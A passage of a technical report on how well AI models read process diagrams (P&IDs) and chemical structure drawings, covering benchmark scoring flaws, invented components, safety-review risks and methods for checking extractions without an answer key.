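Invented parts would lower a model's score only slightly. If it listed all 11 valves correctly and added a twelfth that doesn't exist, the list would still be complete, related and coherent. Losing one mark for correctness would lower the score from 1.00 to 0.95.

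GPT-5-mini graded the answers and was also one of the models tested. It ranked first when given the image, and second to GPT-5 when given the file or the graph. If it favours answers like its own, its scores are too high. This wouldn't explain why text beat the image, though, because all eight models scored higher with text.

Alimin and Schweidtmann checked the grader against a measure of each answer's similarity to the reference, not against human graders. The similarity measure was worse. A correct but detailed answer from Claude Opus 4.1 about the safety valve scored only 0.58 on it, about the same as Haiku's wrong answer.

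Other studies of engineering drawings have used stricter methods. In *LED-BENCH* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues had three models grade each answer without knowing which model wrote it, and gave credit only if all the essential content was right. The verdicts matched those of human graders on 95.6% of 90 sampled answers. In *Enginuity* (2026), Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues never let a model grade its own answers. They also found that scoring answers by shared words is too harsh on technical descriptions. For example, "self-locking nut" barely matches "NUT, SELF-LOCKING, HE" in a parts list.

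Eight of the 19 questions in the ChatP&ID test have a single value as their answer, such as 6.0 bar or DN 80. A short program could check those answers without any model.

The reference answers also contain errors. The answer for the design pressure of pump P4711 is "10.0 m (pressure head)", which is a height of liquid, not a pressure. Another answer puts valve TV4712.02 on the return line to the tank, where the other answers have PV4712.02. The plant also has a TV4750.03, so someone seems to have mixed up the two tags. A model that gave the right tag could have lost marks for it.

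### How far the result carries

Each score in the main table is an average of 38 answers. If a right answer earns 0.5 more than a wrong one, each additional right answer raises the average by about 0.013. GPT-5's 18-point gap between image and graph then equals about 14 answers, which is hard to attribute to chance. Its 5-point gap between file and graph equals about four answers.

When given the image, GPT-5-mini scored 0.83 and GPT-5 scored 0.76, a difference of five or six answers. The two models tied on single values, and nearly all of the difference came from the seven questions about lists and paths. This is poor evidence that the smaller model reads P&IDs better, because there were so few questions and GPT-5-mini was the grader.

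All the questions concern one public drawing, which Alimin and Schweidtmann call relatively simple. They expect models to do worse with images of typical industrial drawings, which have more parts and smaller lettering. Image resizing probably lowered the image scores even for this simple drawing, and newer models can receive the page in more detail. Alimin and Schweidtmann tested no Gemini models, and no one seems to have repeated the comparison with the models of late 2026.

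The file and the graph also had the advantage of coming from design software, so they recorded the plant's contents before any model was involved. Someone with only a scanned P&ID has to convert it first, and mistakes in the conversion would end up in the graph.

*Beyond Pixels* (Ma, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about electrical schematics. It found that models working from pixels failed to capture how the components were connected, and a graph made from the design file was more reliable.

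### Errors with text input

Models still make mistakes when they work from the DEXPI file. GPT-5 scored 0.74 on listing valves and fittings, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.61. GPT-5-mini listed them slightly better from the image (0.85) than from the file (0.79), and the file did not help GPT-4o trace paths (0.55, compared with 0.56 for the image). The file contains every connection, but the model has to match identifiers that may be tens of thousands of tokens apart.

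An earlier study by the same group, *Talking like Piping and Instrumentation Diagrams (P&IDs)* (Alimin, Schulze Balhorn and colleagues, 2025), gives examples of some of these mistakes. The researchers used only graph text and asked models to describe the process, list the valves and recommend safety improvements. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found all 11 valves, Claude 3 Haiku found nine and Llama 3.1 8B found three. Haiku also left out one of the five main pieces of equipment.

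Describing the flow was harder. Models were scored on how much of the route from inlet to outlet they described before their first error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 100% with a condensed graph but 50% with the complete one. GPT-4o got 90% with the condensed graph and 80% with the complete one, and Haiku got 20% with both. Since no image was involved, these models must have misunderstood connections that were correct in the text.

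One of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety recommendations shows the same weakness. The model listed SV 104.01 as the plant's only safety valve, then advised adding others, including one at the outlet of pump P4712. According to the reference answers in the later study, SV 104.01 already protects that outlet. The model had identified the valve but probably not the pump it protects.

Small models struggled even with the condensed graph. In the ChatP&ID tests, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B scored 0.30 when it received the whole graph and 0.72 when VectorRAG selected a few nodes.

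Writing a DEXPI file is even harder. *Separating Engineering Reasoning from DEXPI Serialization in LLM-Based Greenfield Surface-Process Design* (2026) notes that a model must handle the engineering, the standard's data model and the XML together. Forcing the right structure makes the output easier to check but doesn't correct the engineering. For converting a drawing, it is probably safer to ask the model for a plain list of items and connections and have ordinary software write the file.

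### Counts of parts that don't exist

The ChatP&ID abstract calls raw images and DEXPI files "prone to hallucinations", but the study doesn't measure how often models invent parts. In its one detailed example of a failure with an image, Haiku misread the pressure of a real valve. The two correct answers shown beside it came from stronger models that used the graph, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of the image.

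The study's list of common failures covers models that are too small, inputs that are too long or cluttered, endless tool calls, rambling answers, slow local models and wasteful repetition of prompts. It doesn't mention invented equipment.

One of the 19 questions tests whether a model will invent a connection. It asks whether liquid can still reach the tank while heat exchanger H1007 is out of service, and tells the model to describe the alternative path. According to the reference answer, a bypass would need a connection that doesn't exist. A model that described a bypass as if it were there would have invented a pipe, but the study reports only an average for all five path questions.

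Zhu and colleagues come closest to reporting how many items and connections a model invents. They had Gemini 3.0 Pro convert two P&IDs into graphs, ten times with each method. The drawing of a nitrogen plant has 38 tagged items and 53 connections, and the drawing of a flue gas plant has 73 tagged items and 101 connections. They counted extra items and connections, but the only total they published also includes missing ones and connections of the wrong type.

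We can estimate the extras by subtraction. With the simplest method, Gemini got 86.32% of the nitrogen plant's items and 55.58% of its connections right. The number missing or of the wrong type was therefore about

38 × 0.137 + 53 × 0.444 ≈ 29.

The published total was 45.6, which leaves about 17 extras. The same calculation for all four methods gives:

| Method | Nitrogen plant: missing or wrong type | Extra | Flue gas plant: missing or wrong type | Extra |
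|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, from the image | 29 | 17 | 57 | 11 |
| One step, with a process summary | 26 | 15 | 50 | 10 |
| Two steps | 26 | 25 | 63 | 54 |
| Two steps, with a process summary and design rules | 10 | 14 | 26 | 22 |

The second drawing appears in the results as a slime and off-gas plant, so these estimates rely on the assumption that it is the flue gas drawing. The extras include misread tags and pipes attached to the wrong item, so they are an upper limit on fabrication.

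When Gemini worked directly from the image, it left out more than it added, especially on the larger drawing. The two-step methods behave differently because only the first step uses the image. That step lists the tags, and it found nearly all of them. The second step works out the connections from the text of the tag names. In the best version, it also receives a summary of the process and a document on how engineers usually connect and control equipment.

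Zhu and colleagues favour this last version, which got 80.58% of the nitrogen plant's connections right and 74.12% of the flue gas plant's. But it predicts where pipes should go instead of following them in the drawing. On the flue gas plant it produced about twice as many extra connections as the one-step methods, and up to about a quarter of its connections had no match in the reference. The researchers didn't try the design rules with the one-step method, so the improvement may come more from the rules than from splitting the task. The first step looks useful for making an equipment list, but the connections should come from the drawing.

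Other studies describe invented parts without counting them:

- *Sketch2Simulation* (2026), which converts simpler process flow diagrams into simulations, names invented equipment and inconsistent connections as common failures. Its system lists the equipment first and then allows connections only between listed items. This prevents a pipe to a nonexistent pump, unless the pump got into the list in the first step. A later step deliberately adds mixers and splitters that the simulator needs, so the finished model contains items that aren't in the drawing.
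- *VLM-CAD* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on 122 noisy circuit diagrams. The models often took lines that merely cross for lines that join. On a P&ID, this error would connect two separate pipes.
- Stürmer, Graumann and Koch (2024), in *Transforming Engineering Diagrams*, trained a specialised program that isn't a language model. On 12 real P&IDs from a reactor design, it scored 83.63% for finding items and 75.46% for connections. When they looked through its output, they found diagonal connections that weren't in the drawings, so this problem isn't limited to language models.

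Scoring can also hide invented parts. Kumar and colleagues asked models to list the parts in military repair diagrams and lowered the score for missed parts but not for extra ones. Their prompt also asked for part numbers, which are in a separate table that the models didn't receive, so any number a model gave was probably a guess. The scoring ignored these numbers.

A model can invent a symbol and still report the correct total. Li, Yang and Xu (2026) show in *Counting Symbols on Technical Drawings* that this can happen when a model misses one symbol and counts an unrelated one. The best model in their test, Gemini 3.8 Flash, got 59.3% of the counts right across floor plans, circuits, mechanical drawings and molecules. If a model reports 11 valves on the reference P&ID, someone still has to check that it counted the correct symbols.

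No published study seems to give a rate at which models invent components in P&IDs, from either images or text. There is better evidence that models get connections wrong. In *LED-BENCH*, Li and colleagues tested eleven models on large mechanical, architectural and transport drawings, and the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 52.65%. In a sample of errors, 47.3% came from working out how things relate and 12.1% from reading local details. Adding four overlapping close-ups to the full drawing raised the average score of four models from 36.38% to 49.34%. The test includes no P&IDs, but overlapping close-ups are easy to try on one.

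### Why an invented valve matters in a safety review

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a plant section by section and asks what could go wrong. For each problem, such as a blocked outlet or rising pressure, they look for equipment that would prevent an accident. If a model has invented a relief valve, the team may decide that a pipe or vessel is safe and move on. If the model has left out a real one, they will probably recommend a valve that the plant already has, and someone will notice when installing it.

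In the reference P&ID, the tank's safety valve opens at 6.0 bar, but the tank can withstand no more than 0.1 bar, so the valve can't protect it. Pumps and heat exchangers with design pressures of up to 60 bar also have missing or unclear relief arrangements, according to the reference answers. If a model filled these gaps with the valves that engineers would normally put there, its version of the plant would look safer than the real one. The two-step method with design rules carries this risk, because a review is supposed to find where a plant departs from the usual rules.

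For maintenance, missing a connection can be as dangerous as inventing one. Before anyone opens a tank, the crew has to close off every pipe that could feed it. If the model invents a shut-off valve, a line could seem closed off when it isn't, and if the model misses a pipe, the crew won't know to close it.

One question in the ChatP&ID test is which valves to close to isolate tank T4750 from all upstream equipment. The reference answer is HV4750.01 and PV4712.02. According to another reference answer, safety valve SV 104.01 also discharges into the tank. The first answer may omit this valve because its line comes from a pump downstream of the tank, but a crew that closed only the two listed valves would still have an open line into the tank.

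## Checking an extraction when there is no answer key

Every score so far compares a model's output with a reference structure. Someone who extracts data from new documents has no reference, but they can compare each reading with the drawing, with other readings and with the rest of the document. It makes sense to run the cheap checks on every drawing and save a chemist's time for the cases that remain open. For molecules, this order works well:

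| Step | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look for a machine-readable original | all reading errors, if one exists | a file or name that doesn't match the drawing | a search per document |
| 2. Crop and enlarge each structure | labels too small to read | structures that the cropping skips | seconds |
| 3. Read it with a specialised program | many errors that general models make | drawings unlike its training data | about a second |
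| 4. Parse the output | broken strings and stray fragments | valid but wrong structures | almost nothing |
| 5. Redraw it and compare | added, missing or moved parts | small differences | about a second by program, a minute by eye |
| 6. Compare independent readings | errors that only one reader makes | errors that readers share | a few seconds |
| 7. Send disagreements to a chemist | most errors in the doubtful cases | errors that passed every earlier step | a minute or more per structure |

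### From the document to a parsed string

The surest way to avoid inventing an atom is to use a machine-readable source instead of the picture. The US patent office publishes structure files with many of its patents, and some journals ask authors to supply SMILES strings. For a plant diagram, the design software may be able to export a DEXPI file. A PDF can store a drawing as lines and letters with exact positions instead of pixels. The search system in *Multimodal Search in Chemical Documents and Reactions* (2025) reads such drawings directly with ChemScraper and uses a separate method for pixel images.

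A name in the text can also supply or correct a structure. In *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2025) present ChemEAGLE, a system for extracting reactions that they have since updated with 2026 models. In one article, the starting materials it had assembled from a figure had a group at position 4. In the names given in the text, the group was at position 5, and the system correctly used those. Names can be wrong too, so a conflict between a name and a drawing should go to a chemist.

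Cropping can lose whole structures. *VERDICT* (Guan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels structure drawings from open-access articles without an answer key. On 20 test figures, its cropping program found 36 of the 41 structures counted by a vision-language model. Unnecessary crops did little harm because later checks rejected them, but those checks cannot recover a structure that the program never cropped.

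A specialised program such as MolScribe is still a sensible tool to try first on drawings of single molecules. *ViCoR* (Yuan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested MolScribe and GPT-5.6 Sol on two sets of low-resolution crops from journals. MolScribe got 73.5% and 61.8% exactly right, compared with 49.0% and 52.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper didn't test GPT-6 Astra. MolScribe also gives atom positions, which help with redrawing.

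Checking whether the output parses catches few errors, since only 12 of OCSRGlyph's 344 wrong readings were invalid SMILES. Hu and colleagues ran RxnMiner on 10,107 figures and checked the molecules from a random 1,000 of them. RDKit could parse 25,223 of the 25,225 strings, although RxnMiner's F1 for complete reactions was only 71.0%.

A few extra rules catch more errors with little extra work. Guan and colleagues reject any structure that contains a placeholder atom or has fewer than six non-hydrogen atoms. When they compared readings by a looser method, two or more readers agreed on 2,193 additional outputs, and every one was a fragment or contained a placeholder. The size limit also rejects real molecules such as acetonitrile, which has three non-hydrogen atoms, so it suits a collection of drug-like compounds better than a list of solvents. A later audit found 20 outputs that consisted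 of one tiny component repeated many times. These had passed the size limit and two readers had agreed on them, so the team added a rule against repeats.

If the article gives a molecular formula or an exact mass, the program can also check the extracted structure against it. Paracetamol is C8H9NO2, and the version with an invented chlorine is C8H8ClNO2, so comparing the formulas reveals the error. This check can't detect an isomer such as metacetamol.

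### Redrawing the structure

An extra chlorine is easy to see when the redrawn structure sits next to the original in the same orientation. Attempts to automate the comparison have had very different results.

Guan and colleagues tested a simple check on 263 drawings from American Chemical Society journals with known structures. Their program redrew each extracted structure with RDKit, resized the redrawing and the original to 256 by 256 pixels, and calculated how similar they were and how much their dark areas overlapped. A randomly chosen correct extraction scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one only 54.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The program didn't align the pictures or allow for different fonts and bond lengths, so the score mostly reflected drawing style.

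Yuan and colleagues solved the alignment problem by drawing every atom where the reader had found it on the page. Their program, ViCoR, works in four steps:

1. It places the source and the redrawn structure side by side.
2. A small vision-language model, trained on 1.3 million computer-made examples, decides whether they match.
3. If they don't, the model receives the redrawn structure with numbered atoms and returns edits, such as deleting an atom or changing a bond.
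4. The program applies the edits and checks again, for up to three rounds. It rejects any structure that still doesn't match.

On the first set of journal drawings, this raised the share of correct structures from MolScribe's 73.5% to 88.3%. ViCoR accepted 89.0% of the structures, and 97.5% of those were right. When structures were redrawn in the toolkit's usual layout instead of with the original atom positions, it accepted 78.1%, and only 89.7% of those were right. So anyone comparing redrawings by eye should keep the original positions if the extraction tool supplies them.

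A general model can also act as the checker. When GPT-5.6 Sol received the drawing and MolScribe's string and could revise the string, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 78.9%. That is a useful gain from a model that got fewer than half of these drawings right on its own, but it is about a third of ViCoR's.

Lyu and Ke's program can also compare pictures, but it does so only during training, and it only compares the predicted structure with the correct one. It therefore can't check a reading without an answer key.

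Redrawing may also help with plant diagrams, though it seems no one has tested it on P&IDs. Yuan and colleagues adapted ViCoR to hand-drawn business process charts, which are boxes joined by arrows. The share of fully correct charts rose from 41.6% to 62.1% with one reader and from 50.4% to 68.8% with another.

### Comparing independent readings

To compare two readings, a program converts each string to its canonical form or to an InChIKey, a short code calculated from the structure.

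Guan and colleagues ran DECIMER, MolScribe, MolNexTR (another graph builder) and their own fine-tuned vision-language model on the 263 journal drawings. They then accepted a structure only if enough of the four readers agreed on it:

| Rule | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the most common reading | 263 | 67 | 74.5% |
| At least two agree | 215 | 24 | 88.8% |
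| At least three agree | 137 | 2 | 98.5% |
| All four agree | 59 | 1 | 98.3% |

Requiring three readers to agree removed nearly all the errors but rejected almost half of the drawings. Requiring all four rejected many more without improving accuracy. The three-reader rule was right 95.8% to 99.2% of the time on three other sets of drawings. Running all four readers took a median of 3.5 seconds per drawing, or about an hour on one graphics processor for 1,000 drawings.

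The number of readers matters as well as the number that agree. When the team added OCSRGlyph as a fifth reader, structures with three matching readings were right 95.5% of the time on the journal drawings, down from about 98% with four readers. The difference could be chance, but three out of five is a weaker requirement than three out of four.

The comparison can also hide differences. In their study of training data, Guan and colleagues kept only the largest fragment of a salt before comparing readings, so the readings still match if a reader invents a counter-ion.

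### An example with 1,000 drawings and two readers

MolScribe read 73.5% of the drawings in Yuan and colleagues' first set of journal drawings correctly, and MolNexTR read 73.2%. Suppose both programs read 1,000 drawings at these accuracies, and we accept a structure only if they agree.

If the errors are independent, both programs are right on

1,000 × 0.735 × 0.732 ≈ 538 drawings

and both are wrong on

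1,000 × 0.265 × 0.268 ≈ 71 drawings.

Two wrong readings pass the check only if they match. A drawing can be misread in many ways, so we assume that two wrong readings match in one case out of 20. About four of the 542 accepted structures would then be wrong, an error rate of 0.7%.

Yuan and colleagues report what actually happened. The two programs agreed on 74.3% of the drawings, and 91.83% of those structures were right. Per 1,000 drawings, that gives 743 accepted structures, of which 61 are wrong:

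| | Independent errors | Actual results |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 538 | 682 |
| Same wrong structure | 4 | 61 |
| Readings disagree | 458 | 257 |
| Error rate among accepted structures | 0.7% | 8.2% |

In fact, both programs were wrong on 215 drawings instead of 71, because a drawing that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong structure 28% of the time (61 of 215) instead of 5%. MolScribe and MolNexTR are both graph builders and were probably trained on much the same drawings, so they are likely to make similar mistakes.

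Accepting only the structures both models agreed on still cut the error rate from about 26% to 8%, but it left 257 drawings for a chemist to check. MolScribe had read 53 of those correctly and MolNexTR another 50. A second model with a different design and training data should remove more of the shared errors, even if it is less accurate overall.

### Repeated readings by one model

Running the same model several times is easier than installing several programs. Andonian and colleagues had MarkushGlyph generate eight answers per drawing with some randomness, converted the valid ones to a standard form and kept the most frequent. On the older Markush score, this raised accuracy by 2.4 points on IP5-M, 0.9 on M2S and 4.0 on USPTO-M. The last two gains were one drawing out of 103 and three out of 74, so only the IP5-M gain, about 21 drawings, is large enough to be much help in estimating the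 benefit. Under the stricter test, the gains were 2.6 to 2.9 points.

Voting can correct occasional errors, but not an error the model makes most of the time. Suppose a smudge makes an OH label look like F, and the model writes fluorine 70% of the time. Fluorine then gets at least five of the eight votes 81% of the time, so the majority is wrong more often than a single answer. All eight answers also start from the same visual tokens, so repeating the request can't recover a label that the software blurred when it resized the image.

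Guan and colleagues found consistent errors in DECIMER's readings. They drew new pictures of the molecules DECIMER had reported and had it read those. It returned the same molecule 92.2% of the time, although it had read only 37.6% of the original drawings correctly. Asking a model to check its own answer may likewise produce the same answer again.

### Confidence scores and refusals

Some programs give a confidence score with each structure. In Guan and colleagues' test, MolScribe's scores averaged 0.876 for correct readings and 0.810 for wrong ones, so the two groups overlapped heavily. Yuan and colleagues had to set a confidence threshold that rejected nearly half of MolScribe's structures before 97.5% of the rest were right.

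Chen and colleagues got more useful scores by training a separate program to predict whether each extracted reaction was correct. The program uses a language model's answers to questions about the figure and a record of how the system produced the reaction. Its scores were well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the reactions with a score of 0.8 were right. The scores differed from the actual accuracy by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the language model's own stated confidence.

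Checking the 20% of reactions with the lowest scores would have found 68% of the errors. But the program gave a high score to 14% of the reactions with a misread structure, compared with only 1% of those with an unresolved R group. A plausible invented atom is therefore one of the errors this check is most likely to miss.

Whether the model answers or refuses is a simpler sign of a correct reading than agreement between programs, but a weaker one. GPT-5.5 gave an answer for 202 of Guan and colleagues' 263 drawings, and 38 of those answers were wrong. Requiring two of four programs to agree produced accepted structures for more drawings, and only 24 of them were wrong.

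No one seems to have tested yet how letting a model answer "unreadable" affects its readings of structure drawings, but a person can check by running the same sample of drawings with and without an instruction that allows that answer. The comparison needs to include the correct readings lost as well as the errors avoided.

### What a chemist should check

A general model can provide a first draft for the hardest drawings, those on which no two readers agree. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the 48 drawings that their two-reader rule had rejected. It answered 27 and got 20 right, at an estimated cost of $1.31. Three attempts per drawing with majority voting produced the same 20. Seven of the 27 answers were wrong, so the drafts still need checking. Where readers did agree, GPT-5.5 was 15 to 26 points less accurate than the agreed reading, so it is a poor replacement for the specialised programs.

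Chen and colleagues measured the cost of human checking. Four annotators worked through 424 reaction figures, which contained 8.5 reactions on average:

| Workflow | Time per figure | Reactions right |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | none | about 82% |
| Check only the 35% of reactions with low or medium scores | 4 minutes | 96.6% |
| Check every reaction | 11 minutes | 99.4% |
| Extract everything by hand | 34 minutes | 98.4% |

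Correcting the system's output was faster and slightly more accurate than starting from scratch. Checking only the doubtful reactions saved another seven minutes per figure but left about one reaction in 30 wrong. That error rate may be acceptable in training data for a prediction model, but not in a patent search, where one wrong compound can matter.

The chemist needs the source crop, the redrawn structure and the competing readings on one screen, with the differences marked. If nobody can tell what the drawing shows, the record should keep the crop and leave the structure blank.

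### Systems that combine language models and specialised readers

Current extraction systems automate several of these steps. In ChemEAGLE, specialised programs find and read the molecules, and other software puts a numbered box around each one. The language model then decides which molecule belongs to which reaction and refers to each molecule by number, so it rarely has to write a structure. It can correct a misread atom label, but a program checks and applies the change.

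In ChemEAGLE's output, 97% to 98% of the reactants and products were copied from a specialised program's reading, and 91% to 98% of those copies were right. Of the few molecules the language model wrote itself, 70% to 82% were right. Chen and colleagues also gave the same tools to two general coding agents, which could use them as they liked. The better agent reached an F1 of 47.7% for exactly correct reactions, compared with 82.2% for ChemEAGLE. The agents had written or edited 71% to 79% of their wrong molecules instead of copying them. In a similar pipeline, the language model should pass on structures by number instead of retyping them.

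ChemEAGLE scored only 25.0% on the benchmark from Hu and colleagues. The two tests used different figures and scoring rules, and may have used different versions of the system, but the gap is a good reason to test any pipeline on one's own documents.

RxnMiner, from Hu and colleagues, similarly uses a program called MolParser to read the structures first, and the language model crops any that MolParser missed. The model then matches the structures to table rows and compound numbers, and a rule-based program fills in the variable groups. RxnMiner labels each molecule in the output to show whether a program read it from the figure, derived it from a template, or took it from the language model, so a reviewer can check the language model's molecules first. It also redraws the finished reactions for inspection.

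Another combined system, MinerU.Chem (August 2026), scored an F1 of 2.0% on the same benchmark, which requires complete reactions with every variable group filled in. The score therefore doesn't measure how well MinerU.Chem reads single molecules.

Elsevier now uses LG's vision system to help extract compounds from patents and articles for its commercial database, Reaxys, according to a September 2026 press release, *Elsevier and LG AI Research unlock more chemistry hidden in scientific images*. The system finds molecules, interprets reaction diagrams and recognises structures, the same three tasks as the pipeline in *MolMole* (2025). Elsevier tests each extraction process against existing Reaxys data before using it, and plans to add reactions next. The release gives no error rate, so users can't tell how often a structure in the database is wrong.

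### Auditing a sample

These checks do not measure the error rate of the accepted structures. To estimate it, a chemist compares a random sample of them with the source drawings. The sample excludes rejected structures because they are harder and would make the estimate too high.

Take the 743 accepted structures from the example. Suppose a chemist checks 200 of them and finds 16 wrong, or 8%. With *p* as the error rate in the sample, *n* as the sample size and *z* = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval is

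(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For *p* = 0.08 and *n* = 200, this gives 5.0% to 12.6%, or between 37 and 94 wrong structures in the whole set. At the pace of the annotators in Chen and colleagues' study, about 76 seconds per reaction, the audit would take a little over four hours. A larger sample narrows the interval, but slowly:

| Structures checked | Wrong | 95% interval for the error rate |
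|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 3.2% to 18.8% |
| 100 | 8 | 4.1% to 15.0% |
| 200 | 16 | 5.0% to 12.6% |
| 400 | 32 | 5.7% to 11.1% |

Guan and colleagues audited their own collection this way. A chemist checked 200 structures on which at least three readers had agreed and 200 on which exactly two had, without knowing which group each came from. In the first group, 198 of 199 were right (interval 97.2% to 99.9%). In the second, 183 of 191 were right (interval 92.0% to 97.9%). The chemist couldn't judge the other ten drawings, nine of them in the second group. If all nine of those structures were wrong, the second group's accuracy would fall to 91.5%.

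If the chemist also notes which wrong structures contain an invented part, the audit gives a fabrication rate with its own interval. In the example, if five of the 16 wrong structures contain one, the rate is 2.5%, with an interval of 1.1% to 5.7%.

Auditing accepted structures doesn't reveal the ones missing from the output. To find those, someone has to pick pages at random, count the structures on each and look for them in the data. Guan and colleagues' cropping test did this on a small scale. The program found 36 of 41 structures, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 74.5% to 94.7%, so it could be missing anywhere from one structure in 19 to one in four.
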